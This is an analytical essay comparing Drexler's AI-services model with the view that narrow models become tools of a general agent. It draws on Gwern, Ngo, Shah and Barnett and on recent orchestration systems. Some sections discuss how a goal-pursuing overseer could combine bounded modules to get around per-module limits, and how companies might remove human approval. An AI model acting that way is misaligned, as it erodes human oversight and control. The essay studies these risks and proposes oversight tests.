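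A small model trained on a larger model's outputs doesn't always match the larger model's performance. Kadekodi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write and carry out 1,000 practice requests for each tool, then trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the records, with one add-on for choosing the tool and a separate one for filling in each tool's inputs. They report a 46 percent improvement, apparently in percentage points, which would put Qwen at about 62 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for GPT-5-mini.

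The teacher should never label the test data, because a student that copied all of the teacher's answers, including its mistakes, would then get a perfect score. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small models to flag harmful text and tests them on labels that did not come from the teacher. Its teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, was the best of the candidates but scored only 0.517 out of 1 on a measure that averages accuracy across the types of harm.

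The number of labeled examples a narrow model needs to replace a language model varies widely by task. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) compares a 27-billion-parameter language model, given no examples, with Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that classifies a text by its words. On sorting news and forum posts by topic, Naive Bayes matched the language model's accuracy after about 10,000 labeled texts and cost between ten and nearly a thousand times less to run. On the sentiment of Amazon reviews, it was still less accurate after 10,000. The two methods can also be combined, so that Naive Bayes classifies the texts it is confident about and passes the rest to the language model. This was more accurate than either method alone on one of the news collections, but only added cost on the forum posts.

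## The case that narrow models are evidence for AI services

Companies will keep using narrow models for some time, because they cost less at high volume and still beat general models on data such as galaxy images and RNA sequences. The AI services view is the larger claim that general capability can come from many such models working together. Drexler wrote the report behind this claim between 2016 and 2018, when almost every AI system did one job.

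Drexler defined services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a 2018 talk, he added that a service does something somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He was arguing against the picture, then common in AI safety, of a single agent that has its own goals, contains all of its abilities and improves by modifying itself. He defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to gain new capabilities, and a collection of services has that ability if it can also develop new services. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, describes Drexler's view as a move from single systems to an ecology.

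### Broad systems coordinate narrower ones

Drexler began with human organizations, such as a chemical company that needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time, because each depends little on the others. A coordinator needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Putting all of this into one opaque system would reproduce the division of labor inside it, hidden from view.

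He expected machine learning to follow the same pattern, and cited a 2017 translation system. Its managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to several small networks from a pool of thousands. The networks all had the same design but specialized during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

Controllers fit this premise well. Orchestrator-8B directs models far more capable than itself, and GPT-4o made better predictions about heart patients with help from two small specialist models. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), an essay by Drexler, gives the much larger example of Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

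Orchestrator-8B fits the case less well than it seems to, because most of the models it calls are general. The translation example also supports the opposite view about as well, because its small networks were parts of one model and were trained together, and many general models now use the same design. A single general model can therefore divide labor among its own parts.

### Services cover a space of tasks

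Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor, and a more general service covers a larger region. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

He thought that software could use such a space to match tasks with services. A neural network would turn the description of a task into an embedding, a list of numbers, and do the same for each service. The software would then compare the task's list *q* with each service's list *s*, for instance by cosine similarity:

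similarity = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose each list has only three numbers, for chemistry, images and sound. A solubility predictor is at (1, 0, 0) and an object detector is at (0, 1, 0). A request to judge from a drawing whether a molecule will dissolve is at (0.8, 0.6, 0). It scores 0.8 with the predictor and 0.6 with the detector, so the software tries the predictor first. The predictor is only a candidate, since it may not accept drawings. A request to tell from a pump's sound whether it is about to fail is at (0, 0, 1). It scores 0 with both services, so it falls in a gap in what they cover.

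Real embeddings consist of tens to thousands of numbers, which the network learns in training. Searching them is fast. Drexler cited a method that finds the 100 nearest entries among more than 10 million in milliseconds.

A task that no existing service covers goes to a service that develops other services. Drexler described these development services as larger tiles that are slow and resource-intensive the first time somebody uses them. Some would adapt quickly to a new task from a supply of data. Full development systems would back them up by searching over model designs, training methods and datasets. The new model then handles later requests of the same kind with few resources.

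Agents that build models already do much of this. AMID takes a medical-imaging dataset and returns a trained model within 24 hours. Drexler also expected nearby services to supply networks for fine-tuning. AMID did something similar when it put a small classifier on top of an existing network trained on tissue slides.

Choosing a specialist model and building one are still separate, though. HuggingGPT had to choose a model from its list even when none was suitable, and it couldn't have a new one built. AMID starts work when a person supplies a dataset and defines the task. A person therefore still has to notice that a model is missing, collect the data and decide what a good result would be. Agents also sometimes fail to build a good enough model. In *PostTrainBench*, for example, the models that agents trained stayed far behind the official versions on competition mathematics.

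### Products stay separate from development

In the picture that Drexler opposed, the system that acts is also the system that improves itself. Drexler kept the two apart, so that development systems make products and the products do the work. His reasons were practical:

- A translation service has no use for the machinery that designs AI systems.
- Developers can spend far more computing on development than any single request would justify.
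- They can pool the experience of every copy in use, as the makers of self-driving cars do.
- A product that does not change by itself can go through long tests before release.

Meta's ad rankers fit this premise almost exactly, because the agent that improves a ranker does not score ads and the ranker cannot change its own design.

Drexler also listed eight tasks that advanced AI would take over in developing services, and six of them have close counterparts in systems from 2025 and 2026.

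| Task on Drexler's list | Recent example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting requests | A-MLE receives a ranking model, an objective and a compute budget | Choose the model and the objective |
| Suggesting implementations | A-MLE proposes techniques, with reasons | Approve the ideas or substitute others |
| Developing and testing systems | AMID trains and checks models for medical images | Supply the data and define the task |
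| Monitoring deployed systems | Meta's software tracks the calibration of Instagram's models | Respond to the alerts |
| Assessing feedback from users | YouTube's agent runs live experiments and stops the weak ones | Review the final measurements |
| Upgrading and testing systems | A-MLE retrains a ranker on recent data | Request the refresh and review each launch |

The other two tasks are modeling human concerns and asking for clarification, which general models do in ordinary conversation. Development has moved faster than Drexler expected in one respect. He thought people would have to define the search spaces for automated design "for some time to come", but agents such as AIDE write their own programs instead of choosing from a list that a person drew up.

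The agents that build narrow models fit Drexler's account of AI services less well than the models they build. Drexler wrote that the general capacity to develop services would be a pool of functions that many coordinated services supply, not a thing or an agent. A-MLE is one agent running on one general language model, and it alone covers several rows of the table.

The separation could also weaken if products keep learning after release. Clark quotes a start-up called Noeri, which wants to build such models and complains that most AI is "trained once and then frozen". Tests before release would then cover only the first version of a product.

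Even so, the three premises together make a strong case. Suppose a wholesaler wants to predict late deliveries. An agent builds a predictor in a day, the staff test it, and it then runs for a tiny fraction of a cent per call. The wholesaler can now predict late deliveries, although no model has become more general and the new one only returns a score. If this happens for enough jobs, the collection of models can do most of what people ask of it. The long tail of narrow models would then be a partly built general capability. Cheaper development should make the tail longer, because it justifies building specialists for jobs with fewer calls.

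### Drexler's revisions

The report was published shortly before GPT-2, and Drexler has since acknowledged that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. In 2023, after GPT-4 came out, he reviewed the report section by section and noted what had changed.

His main concession was that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that an all-purpose agent would be more complex than a collection of services, because somebody would have to fit every ability into one system. He said the very broad abilities of single language models weakened this argument significantly but not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and he considered their development likely.

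He kept the rest of the model because developers were still specializing general models through fine-tuning and prompts, which made them cheaper, more reliable and better at particular tasks. He now thought that generality makes specialization easier. He also revised the picture of tiles, which he found too flat. Developers seemed to be building something closer to stable patterns of delegation, in which some models regularly direct others.

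*Orchestrating Intelligence* adds the economic argument that the same amount of computing can train more parameters in total when it is split among smaller models. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The best number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, so the computing needed grows with the square of the model's size. The computing that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, with 10 times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with 100 times as many.

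This overstates the advantage, since each small model has to learn language and basic reasoning before its specialty, and much of what the models store would be the same. Fine-tuning avoids the repeated training, but then the specialists all depend on a general model. The argument does have some experimental support, since TREX's small fine-tuned models beat a far larger general model on half of their tasks.

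Drexler thought that two other obstacles had held specialization back. Experts in hospitals and laboratories rarely know how to train models, and connecting many specialist models took special engineering skill. AI systems can now help with both. Large models would remain as generalists that understand requests, keep track of the context and direct the specialist models.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of Drexler's essays, compares the arrangement to an institution. Competing systems propose plans, people choose among them, specialized systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and others monitor the results. He calls the current state of AI "a pool of resources, not a creature". He accepts that developers may build unified agents but denies that high capability requires them.

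### When general models arrived

In 2019, Drexler supported the first premise partly by pointing to the AI systems of the time. He wrote that AI services were specialized and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across the full range of human knowledge.

Narrow models are no longer evidence for AI services. GPT-6 Astra can write software, and it beat specialized chemical models at predicting several properties of molecules. The argument from learning lost the most support. People have to divide up knowledge because they learn slowly, and Drexler thought similar considerations would apply to machines, but one training run can cover chemistry, finance and engineering.

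The argument from performing tasks has held up better. A ranker that scores ads in a tenth of a second gains nothing from knowing organic chemistry, and carrying that knowledge would cost money on every request. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique published more than four years after the report, also expects companies to use specialists because general models cost more to run. But it argues that training a new model from scratch for every task is wasteful when developers can adapt one general model, and that most important models will therefore descend from a few general ones. This criticism is slightly unfair to Drexler, who had mentioned fine-tuning networks from nearby tasks. It does, however, leave running costs as the main reason to specialize, and those can change quickly.

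Drexler also had a reply in the original report. He never required a service to have narrow knowledge. His example was a superhuman translator with knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, since these improve a translation. Its job is still bounded, because it takes in one text and returns another. A general model that answers one request and stops would count as a service for the same reason.

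### Assembled parts or one trained system

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report in 2019, agreed that services would come first, because systems assembled from separately built parts need less computing. But he expected integrated systems to replace them, task by task, as computing power, data and model capacity grew. He based this on the record of end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once to improve the final result and had already proved more successful in computer vision and language processing.

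In emails that Shah published in part, Drexler answered that an integrated agent seems more flexible and efficient only because its mechanism is hidden. He did not object to training a single service end to end. In the 2018 talk, he questioned whether anybody could train one system for everything. He asked what reward would teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would call that one task.

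Predicting the next token turned out to be a good enough objective for two of Drexler's three examples, chemistry and Greek. Both appear in the text that language models learn from, so training on that single measure teaches a good deal of each. The third, robot control, needs other data. Drexler's reply therefore became much less convincing within a few years.

Later results support Shah on some tasks. General models have overtaken a specialist on astronomy questions, and Gemini alone now beats Gemini with SAM 3 on indirect questions about images. Specialists still do better on data such as galaxy images, but Shah gave no date, so this may only mean that integrated systems have not reached those tasks yet.

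Developers can also mix the two approaches. One reader of Shah's summary suggested that a translation service and a keyboard-correction service could share a language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah agreed that there was a range of possibilities, and thought the main drawback would be that the shared part is harder to interpret. ToolOrchestra falls within this range because its training adjusted the controller to improve the final answer but left the models it calls unchanged.

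### What would not count as a service

Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety, objected that the word "service" covers too much. It includes image classifiers, strategic planners and AI researchers, and the more advanced services are hard to distinguish from the general agent that Drexler was arguing against. Shah agreed that "agent" is clearer, but only slightly, because any behavior literally maximizes some measure. That is a fair point about "agent", but it doesn't make "service" more precise.

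The report's wording supports Dai's point. Drexler's list of services includes long-term planning, developing agents, coordinating other services, and giving users seamless access to them. He says that "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to "general", so in his view anyone who thinks an all-purpose agent could do something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. On these definitions, no new ability could count against him. A general model that directs a thousand specialists provides the coordinating service, and one that makes them all unnecessary is a single, very broad service.

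Drexler accepted in the talk that many services, such as self-driving cars, are agents, but said that they would pursue bounded goals. A strategic planner, in his account, would offer options to the people in charge, who would not want to give up their power to choose.

In the discussion of Shah's summary, Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor and give both internet access. Shah thought the result would still differ from Drexler's all-purpose agent, because its goal would depend on the request and people could inspect the plan before it was carried out. But Dai was imagining a hurried builder who had already removed the step that made plans readable to people. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a related worry about the system that combines the services.

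The claims in Drexler's argument that could prove false are therefore about how AI systems are organized. He argues that products do not develop themselves, that tasks have limits, that people keep making the strategic decisions, and that many components share the work. A general model that kept learning in use, pursued open-ended goals and did most of the work itself would be evidence against his argument, even if it called many narrow models.

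## The case that narrow models are infrastructure for a general agent

Drexler's critics mostly accept that companies will use many narrow models. On the infrastructure reading, a general agent will also choose among these models, have new ones built and drop the ones it no longer needs. Gwern Branwen, Richard Ngo and Matthew Barnett have given independent reasons to expect something like this, and the reasons support different parts of the reading. Gwern points to the advantage of being able to act, Ngo to the difficulty of combining modules, and Barnett to the cost of training.

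### An agent can do whatever a tool can

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be made safe by having it work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to a person. The independent writer Gwern responded in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which calls such a system a tool because it only computes answers. A toxicity predictor is a tool in this sense.

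He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except report an answer, and it then behaves exactly like a tool. It therefore matches the tool where actions don't help and can beat it where they do. If *T* is the set of behaviors open to a tool, *A* is the set open to an agent, and *V* measures how good the results are, then *T* is a subset of *A* and

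max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

Most of the essay is about why the agent would be better, not just equal. Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which data to learn from, how long to compute, which settings to train with and how to design a model. The mathematics is clearest for the choice of data. Suppose a system must find the dose above which a compound is toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. With doses picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 test results to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. If it can pick each dose, it tests the midpoint, learns which half contains the cutoff, and repeats. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real problems have noisy results and many dimensions, so the savings are usually much smaller.

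Gwern also described a service this could lead to. A customer uploads a dataset and a measure of how bad different errors are, and a top-level network at a company such as Google designs and tunes a model for it, drawing on thousands of earlier customers' tasks. The customer then sends new data to the best model found so far. Recent agents come close to this. AMID turns a medical-imaging dataset into a trained model, and A-MLE records which techniques worked on which of Meta's rankers. Gwern was right that actions on data, settings and designs are very valuable.

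His economic argument is that people slow a process down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the speed, so competitors who remove the person will pull ahead. The pressure to remove people depends on the job, though. An engineer's approval adds little delay to A-MLE's work, because each training job takes hours or days.

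### What the proof leaves out

Gwern states two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to benefit from early experiments. The first condition is often not met. GPT-5 scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam when it could call other models, and agents in the astronomy test did worse when they had a specialist available. In both cases, the agents were free to ignore the other models but had not learned to do so.

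The proof also leaves out cost. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company has to choose among systems it can afford to train and run. Gwern concedes that systems that act are harder to build, can need far more computing to train, and may need more data, though he expects these systems to win in the long run as computing and datasets grow. A company that needs a late-delivery predictor this month has a fixed budget and fixed data, so the break-even volume matters more to it than the long run. Some jobs, such as ranking ads within a tenth of a second, leave no time for extra actions.

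An argument of this form can also support the opposite conclusion. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) points out that a team of agents can imitate a single agent if each member passes everything it has seen to the next. If cost doesn't matter, the best team is therefore never worse than the best single agent. In practice, members usually pass on only a summary, and any real difference between a team and a single agent comes from what the summary keeps and leaves out.

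Gwern's argument is about agency, which is separate from generality. In one of his examples, YouTube changed its recommender from predicting the next video a person would watch to reinforcement learning, which takes account of how a recommendation affects later viewing. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the change "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The new recommender has agency in Gwern's sense, but it still only recommends videos.

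The infrastructure reading also requires that the best system for choosing data and designs be general. There is decent evidence for this, since language-model agents can try methods that nobody put on an AutoML tool's list. But MLExpert improved so much with further training in machine learning that a specialist in building models may be even better.

### Whether the tool and the agent must be one system

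Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, sees tools and agents as specializing rather than competing. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares intelligence with physical strength. He is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but with a forklift he would be stronger. He therefore treats strength as a property of the person and machine together. A language model that has learned only to predict the next token is like the forklift because it can solve many kinds of problem, has no goals of its own, and can be used by either a person or an AI agent.

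When asked about Gwern's essay, Barak replied that he expected people to build agents and did not think a person must always approve their actions. His point was that training a model to make predictions on a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing into ability. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the computing behind GPT-3.5 went into this stage, and described the rest as a light adapter that turned the predictor into a chatbot. He thinks that if many agents can use the same predictor, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though it might not be any safer.

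A-MLE fits this picture well because engineers can swap Claude, Gemini and GPT models within the same system. The 99.9 percent figure is probably out of date, because developers now train language models with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by acting. This makes the predictor and the agent harder to tell apart than they were in 2023. Barak's reply also gives little support for narrow models, because his forklift is one very large general model. He separates the tool from the agent but gives no reason to have thousands of specialists.

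Rohin Shah's reply to Gwern gives more support to the services reading. He pointed out that separate services could improve AI systems, so the other services would keep getting better without acting on themselves. Meta's rankers, which A-MLE improves, are a good example. The benefits Gwern lists are real, but one system can produce them for another.

Shah nevertheless sided with Gwern on the competition as a whole, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. The month-long campaign on Meta's search ranker shows the harm a boundary can do. The agents did not run the tests on real users, so they could not discover that their first measure of success was misleading. At YouTube, an agent starts the live experiments itself, which removes this boundary but also removes a point at which a person would have looked at a new model before users saw it.

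### Who combines the modules

Ngo's argument starts from the kind of system Drexler describes, in which many services each do a bounded task. He objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Somebody or something has to do the combining. Ngo calls it an overseer, and it is a controller in the terms used so far. His reasoning has three steps:

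1. To handle arbitrary new tasks, the overseer must decide which modules to use, in what order and whether the result is any good. This takes a broad understanding of the world.
2. Complex plans can take a long time to carry out and monitor. Developers may therefore have to train the overseer on very long tasks, and the limits that keep a short task bounded would no longer apply.
3. If the overseer pursues goals, it can use the modules to reach them. Limits on each module then give little protection, since the overseer can get from the combination what no single module would provide.

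The third step assumes that some combination of modules does well on most complex tasks. Ngo thinks that if this were false, developers would use some other approach anyway. His argument therefore applies most strongly where Drexler's plan works best.

He also expects companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The separate systems would merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

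Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, as in Drexler's example of a translator with wide knowledge. He accepted that long-term goals, rather than broad understanding, would make a service dangerous. Even then, people could watch which services the overseer called for which tasks and limit the information that reached each service. Ngo had expected Shah to argue that the overseer could also consist of bounded services, for example one that proposed plans, another that looked for flaws and a third that checked progress. Shah confirmed that he would.

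They then agreed that they differ on how well such a divided overseer would compete with a unified one. Ngo doubted that many complex tasks split cleanly. To write his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he revised as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the critique. He also thought that if many services need the same basic abilities, it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system that could pick up new tasks quickly.

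They also disagreed about human control. Shah imagined an executive using AI advice much as he uses Google Maps, following it nearly always but checking that the road isn't closed. This need not slow a company much, because the AI does most of the thinking. Ngo answered that the AI would then effectively be the chief executive, and the people would be a board of directors ready to stop it. Shah thought boards still have a good deal of control over executives, at least compared with the control people would have over a superintelligence pursuing its own long-term goal.

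### What dividing a task costs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) bears on the point that Ngo and Shah left open. In its mathematical model, a single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up, while a team loses something at each handoff. Splitting the work therefore helps only if it avoids more total loss than a handoff causes.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an agent's chance of a mistake rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step already in its context. Over a 20-step task, this adds 19 mistakes per hundred runs, compared with 9 if two agents do ten steps each. If the handoff causes 3 mistakes per hundred runs, splitting the task still reduces the total by 7. Splitting a six-step task in half avoids 0.9 mistakes and causes 3, so a single agent is better. If the agent did not get worse as its context filled, splitting would never help in this example.

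Under this model, the answer can change with each generation of language models. Better memory for long contexts favors Ngo's unified agent, and more efficient or more accurate handoffs favor Shah's collection of services.

Whether dividing work among agents helps also depends on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compared single agents with teams on four benchmarks. Standard ways of dividing the work consistently did worse than one agent on the two programming benchmarks, where the parts of a task depend closely on one another. Dividing the work looked more useful on the other two, one of which tests long research reports. A stronger language model raised most scores but did not change this pattern. The paper's own method, which takes more account of how a task's parts connect, roughly matched the single agent on programming and used fewer tokens than the other teams.

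*MiroFlow* (2026), which describes a system for open-ended research, reports a similar result. Its team of agents generally scored higher than its single agent, except on GAIA, where the steps of a question mostly have to happen in sequence. In one failure, an agent drew a wrong conclusion from a low-resolution image. The next agent received the conclusion without the details behind it and accepted it, whereas a single agent could have gone back to the image. AOrchestra also delegates its subtasks but did very well on GAIA, so a good design can avoid some of these problems.

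These experiments support Ngo's view on tightly connected tasks such as programming, and they support the services reading on tasks that divide into fairly independent searches. They are imperfect evidence for either view because the team members were general agents with separate contexts. A team of specialists would also have to handle requests that none of its members understood.

Meta's search-ranking campaign is closer to what Shah had in mind. The month-long project ran on short, bounded calls to a language model, with saved records carrying the results forward. However, the goal of reducing the ranker's error persisted throughout because it was built into the harness, the software around the calls. Every call also went to the same general model. The harness divided the work into services, and a developer could remove that division without retraining anything.

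### One expensive model and many cheap ones

In a 2023 critique of Drexler, the AI researcher Barnett objected to training a new model for every task. He first asked readers to suppose that automating any one task, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. He then supposed instead that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

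For *n* tasks, the separate models cost 1,000*n* billion dollars in total, and the general model with its adaptations costs 999 + *n* billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | General model plus adaptations | Average per task with the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion | $500.5 billion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
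| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion | $2 billion |

The costs are equal for the first task, and the general model is cheaper for every task after that. The effect is larger for less valuable tasks. If automating a task is worth $50 billion, nobody would spend $1 trillion on it, but once the general model exists, automating it costs only $1 billion more. Many specialists become worthwhile at once, so Barnett expected automation to arrive in one large lump, whereas Drexler's picture suggested a gradual spread from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Barnett noted, however, that generality comes in degrees, with GPT-4 more general than GPT-3, so the lump could be spread over several generations of models.

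To keep running costs down, a developer would still fine-tune the general model for a task and then compress it as far as the task allowed. Translation might need only a small model, while a system doing a chief executive's job might need all the general ability available.

Very few companies can pay the fixed cost, so development becomes concentrated and governments would have fewer companies to supervise. But a fault in the general model can carry over into every specialist derived from it. Barnett thought these two effects on safety might roughly cancel out.

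### Dependence without a single agent in charge

Barnett's arithmetic shows why specialists might depend on a few general models. It does not show that one general agent will direct them. A reader of his critique asked who would look for useful tasks and build the specialists, and listed three possible answers:

- The AI itself surveys the economy, decides what to do and does it.
- The company that made the general model finds profitable uses, perhaps with partners.
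- The rest of the economy does it, with thousands of firms building on a model that they rent.

The costs in the table are the same in all three cases, but only the first puts a general agent in charge. The reader saw little difference between that case and the single superintelligent system Drexler was arguing against, and thought the third was OpenAI's plan at the time. Concentrated development is not evidence against Drexler's view either, because according to another reader, he had said he could easily imagine all the services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

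One reader thought that a shared ancestor would nevertheless lead to a single agent, because copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and much the same values, and so would have little to disagree about if they ever acted on long-term goals. Barnett replied that nobody had seen copies of GPT-4 coordinate to pursue long-term goals, and that each was still a bounded service. The reader expected developers to make such models more agent-like, and much of what agents did in the following three years supports this. But neither this nor their shared weights shows whether copies with different instructions, tools and owners would act together.

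Barnett's account also leaves out many of the most heavily used narrow models. Meta's ad rankers learn from records of what particular people did with particular ads. Public text doesn't include these records, so fine-tuning a language model trained on it would save little, and Barnett's $999 billion buys almost nothing that such a ranker needs. Other specialist models do start from an existing model, but a narrow one, such as the tissue-slide network that AMID reused.

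Some specialists fall in between. SHIELD, the small model that removes identifying details from patient notes, learned from labels that Gemini wrote, so it can inherit Gemini's mistakes without containing Gemini's weights. An ad ranker that A-MLE has improved inherits even less, because it learned from Meta's data alone. Replacing the language model in A-MLE would not change how the rankers already in service score ads.

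## Tests that tell the two readings apart

Those rankers fit either reading, and so does a long tail of narrow models. Bayes' rule shows how little counting them can settle. It multiplies the odds between two explanations by a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | services) / P(observation | infrastructure)

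Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing thousands of narrow models in 2026 is 0.95 if the services reading is right and 0.90 if the infrastructure reading is right. Seeing them would multiply the odds in favor of services by about 1.06, moving someone who thought the readings equally likely from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Ten companies with long tails of narrow models would multiply the odds by about 1.7 if they were independent observations, but they are not, because low cost per call explains the narrow models in all of them.

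An observation is stronger evidence when it is much more likely under one reading than the other. Suppose an agent decides for a whole year which narrow models a company needs, without anyone asking it to. If the probability of this is 0.1 under the services reading and 0.6 under the infrastructure reading, observing it multiplies the odds in favor of infrastructure by six. Someone who gave the infrastructure reading a 50 percent chance would then give it about 86 percent.

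Both readings can hold in different places, although the calculation assumes that only one is true. A hospital might buy three specialist models from three companies and have its staff decide when to use each, while a software company lets one agent build and discard models freely. Even the same agents can support both readings. In scientific tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents needed a specialist for galaxy images but did worse with one on astronomy questions. Drexler himself, in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. So it makes sense to test one system at a time and to expect answers that differ by degree.

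### Six questions about a system

One test is who sets the goal and how long it lasts. In a system of services, a client hands over a task with an end and a budget. A general agent in charge would pursue one goal across many tasks, or choose the tasks itself. Even if each session is short, the system as a whole has an open-ended goal if a scheduler restarts the agent with the same objective every time it finishes.

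The permissions in the harness formally determine who can commission, change or retire the narrow models, but practice can differ. If engineers approve 99 proposals out of 100, the proposals may be excellent, or the engineers may have stopped reading them. A company could find out by slipping in a few proposals with known faults, such as a model trained on its own validation data, and counting how many the engineers catch.

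One test is to remove the general agent and see whether the narrow model keeps working. The test has to last months, because almost any finished model would survive for an hour. After three months, an ad ranker's accuracy will have drifted and somebody will need to retrain it. If engineers can do that from the code and notes, the agent was one of several possible suppliers. If only the agent can work with the code it wrote, the company depends on the agent, even though the ranker never calls it.

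One test is to remove the agent's specialists and measure how much its performance drops. A large and lasting drop suggests that the specialists hold much of the system's capability. If the agent soon builds or finds substitutes, the specialists are closer to equipment. Testers should therefore measure the drop twice, immediately and after the agent has had a day to recover. They should also remove whole groups of tools, because if two specialists can stand in for each other, removing one at a time would make both look useless. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies in which removing a single tool made no significant difference to success on cybersecurity tasks.

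Drexler wanted each development function to be explicit and to sit in its own component, and he wanted development kept separate from the finished products. The test therefore has three parts: whether people can see the development steps, whether different components carry them out, and whether the product is separate from its developer. A system can pass some parts and fail others.

A single agent is in charge across several domains only if it can pursue a goal across them. An agent has a particular goal, memory and set of permissions, and separate agents can run on the same model weights. For example, a bank and a hospital might both use copies of the same general model, with no connection between the copies. Shared weights still matter for safety because the copies can make the same mistakes.

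### The results for three systems

The table applies the questions to HuggingGPT, to ToolOrchestra's trained controller and to Meta's A-MLE.

| Question | HuggingGPT | ToolOrchestra | A-MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal, and for how long? | The user, for one request | The user, for one task of up to 50 turns | An engineer, for one session with a compute budget |
| Who can commission, change or retire the narrow models? | Outside developers; the controller only selects | The operator and outside developers; the controller only selects | Engineers; the agent edits and trains trial versions |
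| Do the narrow models work without the general agent? | Yes, one at a time | Yes, one at a time | Yes, until drift makes retraining necessary |
| How much does the agent lose without them? | Nearly all its ability with images and sound | Probably little | Its current job, but none of its abilities |
| Are the development steps visible and separate? | It develops nothing | Yes; researchers trained the controller before use | Visible, but one agent performs them all |
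| Is one general model in charge across many domains? | Yes, but only within a request | No; a small controller directs several general models | No; one agent works on many models, all for ads |

HuggingGPT's test results are the most service-like, but they are weak evidence because it never builds anything. It also depends on specialists partly because ChatGPT handled only text when Shen and colleagues built the system, so removing the captioning model left it unable to describe a photo. A current general model could describe the photo itself. Repeating the removal test every year would show whether the specialists are becoming less important.

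ToolOrchestra's bounded goal and fixed list of tools fit the services reading, but its ability comes mostly from general models. On the customer-service benchmark, the controller called GPT-5 in about 40 percent of its steps. The published results don't show exactly how much the specialists contribute, because Su and colleagues added the specialist and general models at the same time when they compared controllers with and without other models. Removing only the mathematics and coding specialists would separate the two contributions. The drop in performance would probably be small, since the trained controller rarely called them.

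Removing the controller instead would mainly raise costs, since GPT-5 did almost as well with only search and code execution. Neither the controller nor the specialists are the main source of ability.

A-MLE gives the most mixed results. How long its goal lasts is less clear than the table suggests, because each session ends but its lessons pass to later sessions through the shared record. Engineers keep much of the control that Drexler wanted them to have, but a single agent performs all five stages.

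Gao and colleagues attribute most of the productivity gain to the agent's ability to carry work from one stage to the next without an engineer passing it along. That favors the infrastructure reading, in which the general agent's breadth holds the work together. But they compared the agent with engineers using scripts for particular steps, not with a team of separate agents. A better test would give each stage to a different agent that sees only the written output of the stage before. If the results stayed the same, the stages would be services that happen to share a model. If the results became much worse, the single agent's context would contain something useful that the written outputs leave out.

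It is also uncertain how much the engineers' approval limits the agent. Gao and colleagues write that A-MLE's proposals passed review much more often than those from earlier methods, but give no figures. Reviewers attributed this to better statistical analysis and clearer records of failed ideas. Those are good reasons to approve more proposals, but they also make it easier for reviewers to stop looking closely. The planted faults would show whether reviewers were still checking carefully.

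A-MLE could come closer to the infrastructure reading without any change to its language model or its rankers. If Meta stopped requiring approval between stages and let the agent choose which rankers to work on, the answers to the questions about goals and permissions would both change. YouTube's system is already partway there, because an agent in it starts live experiments by itself. Which reading fits a system therefore depends partly on what its owner allows, and a company can keep its system within the services reading if it accepts the delay that approvals cause.

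### Checking the parts and checking the whole

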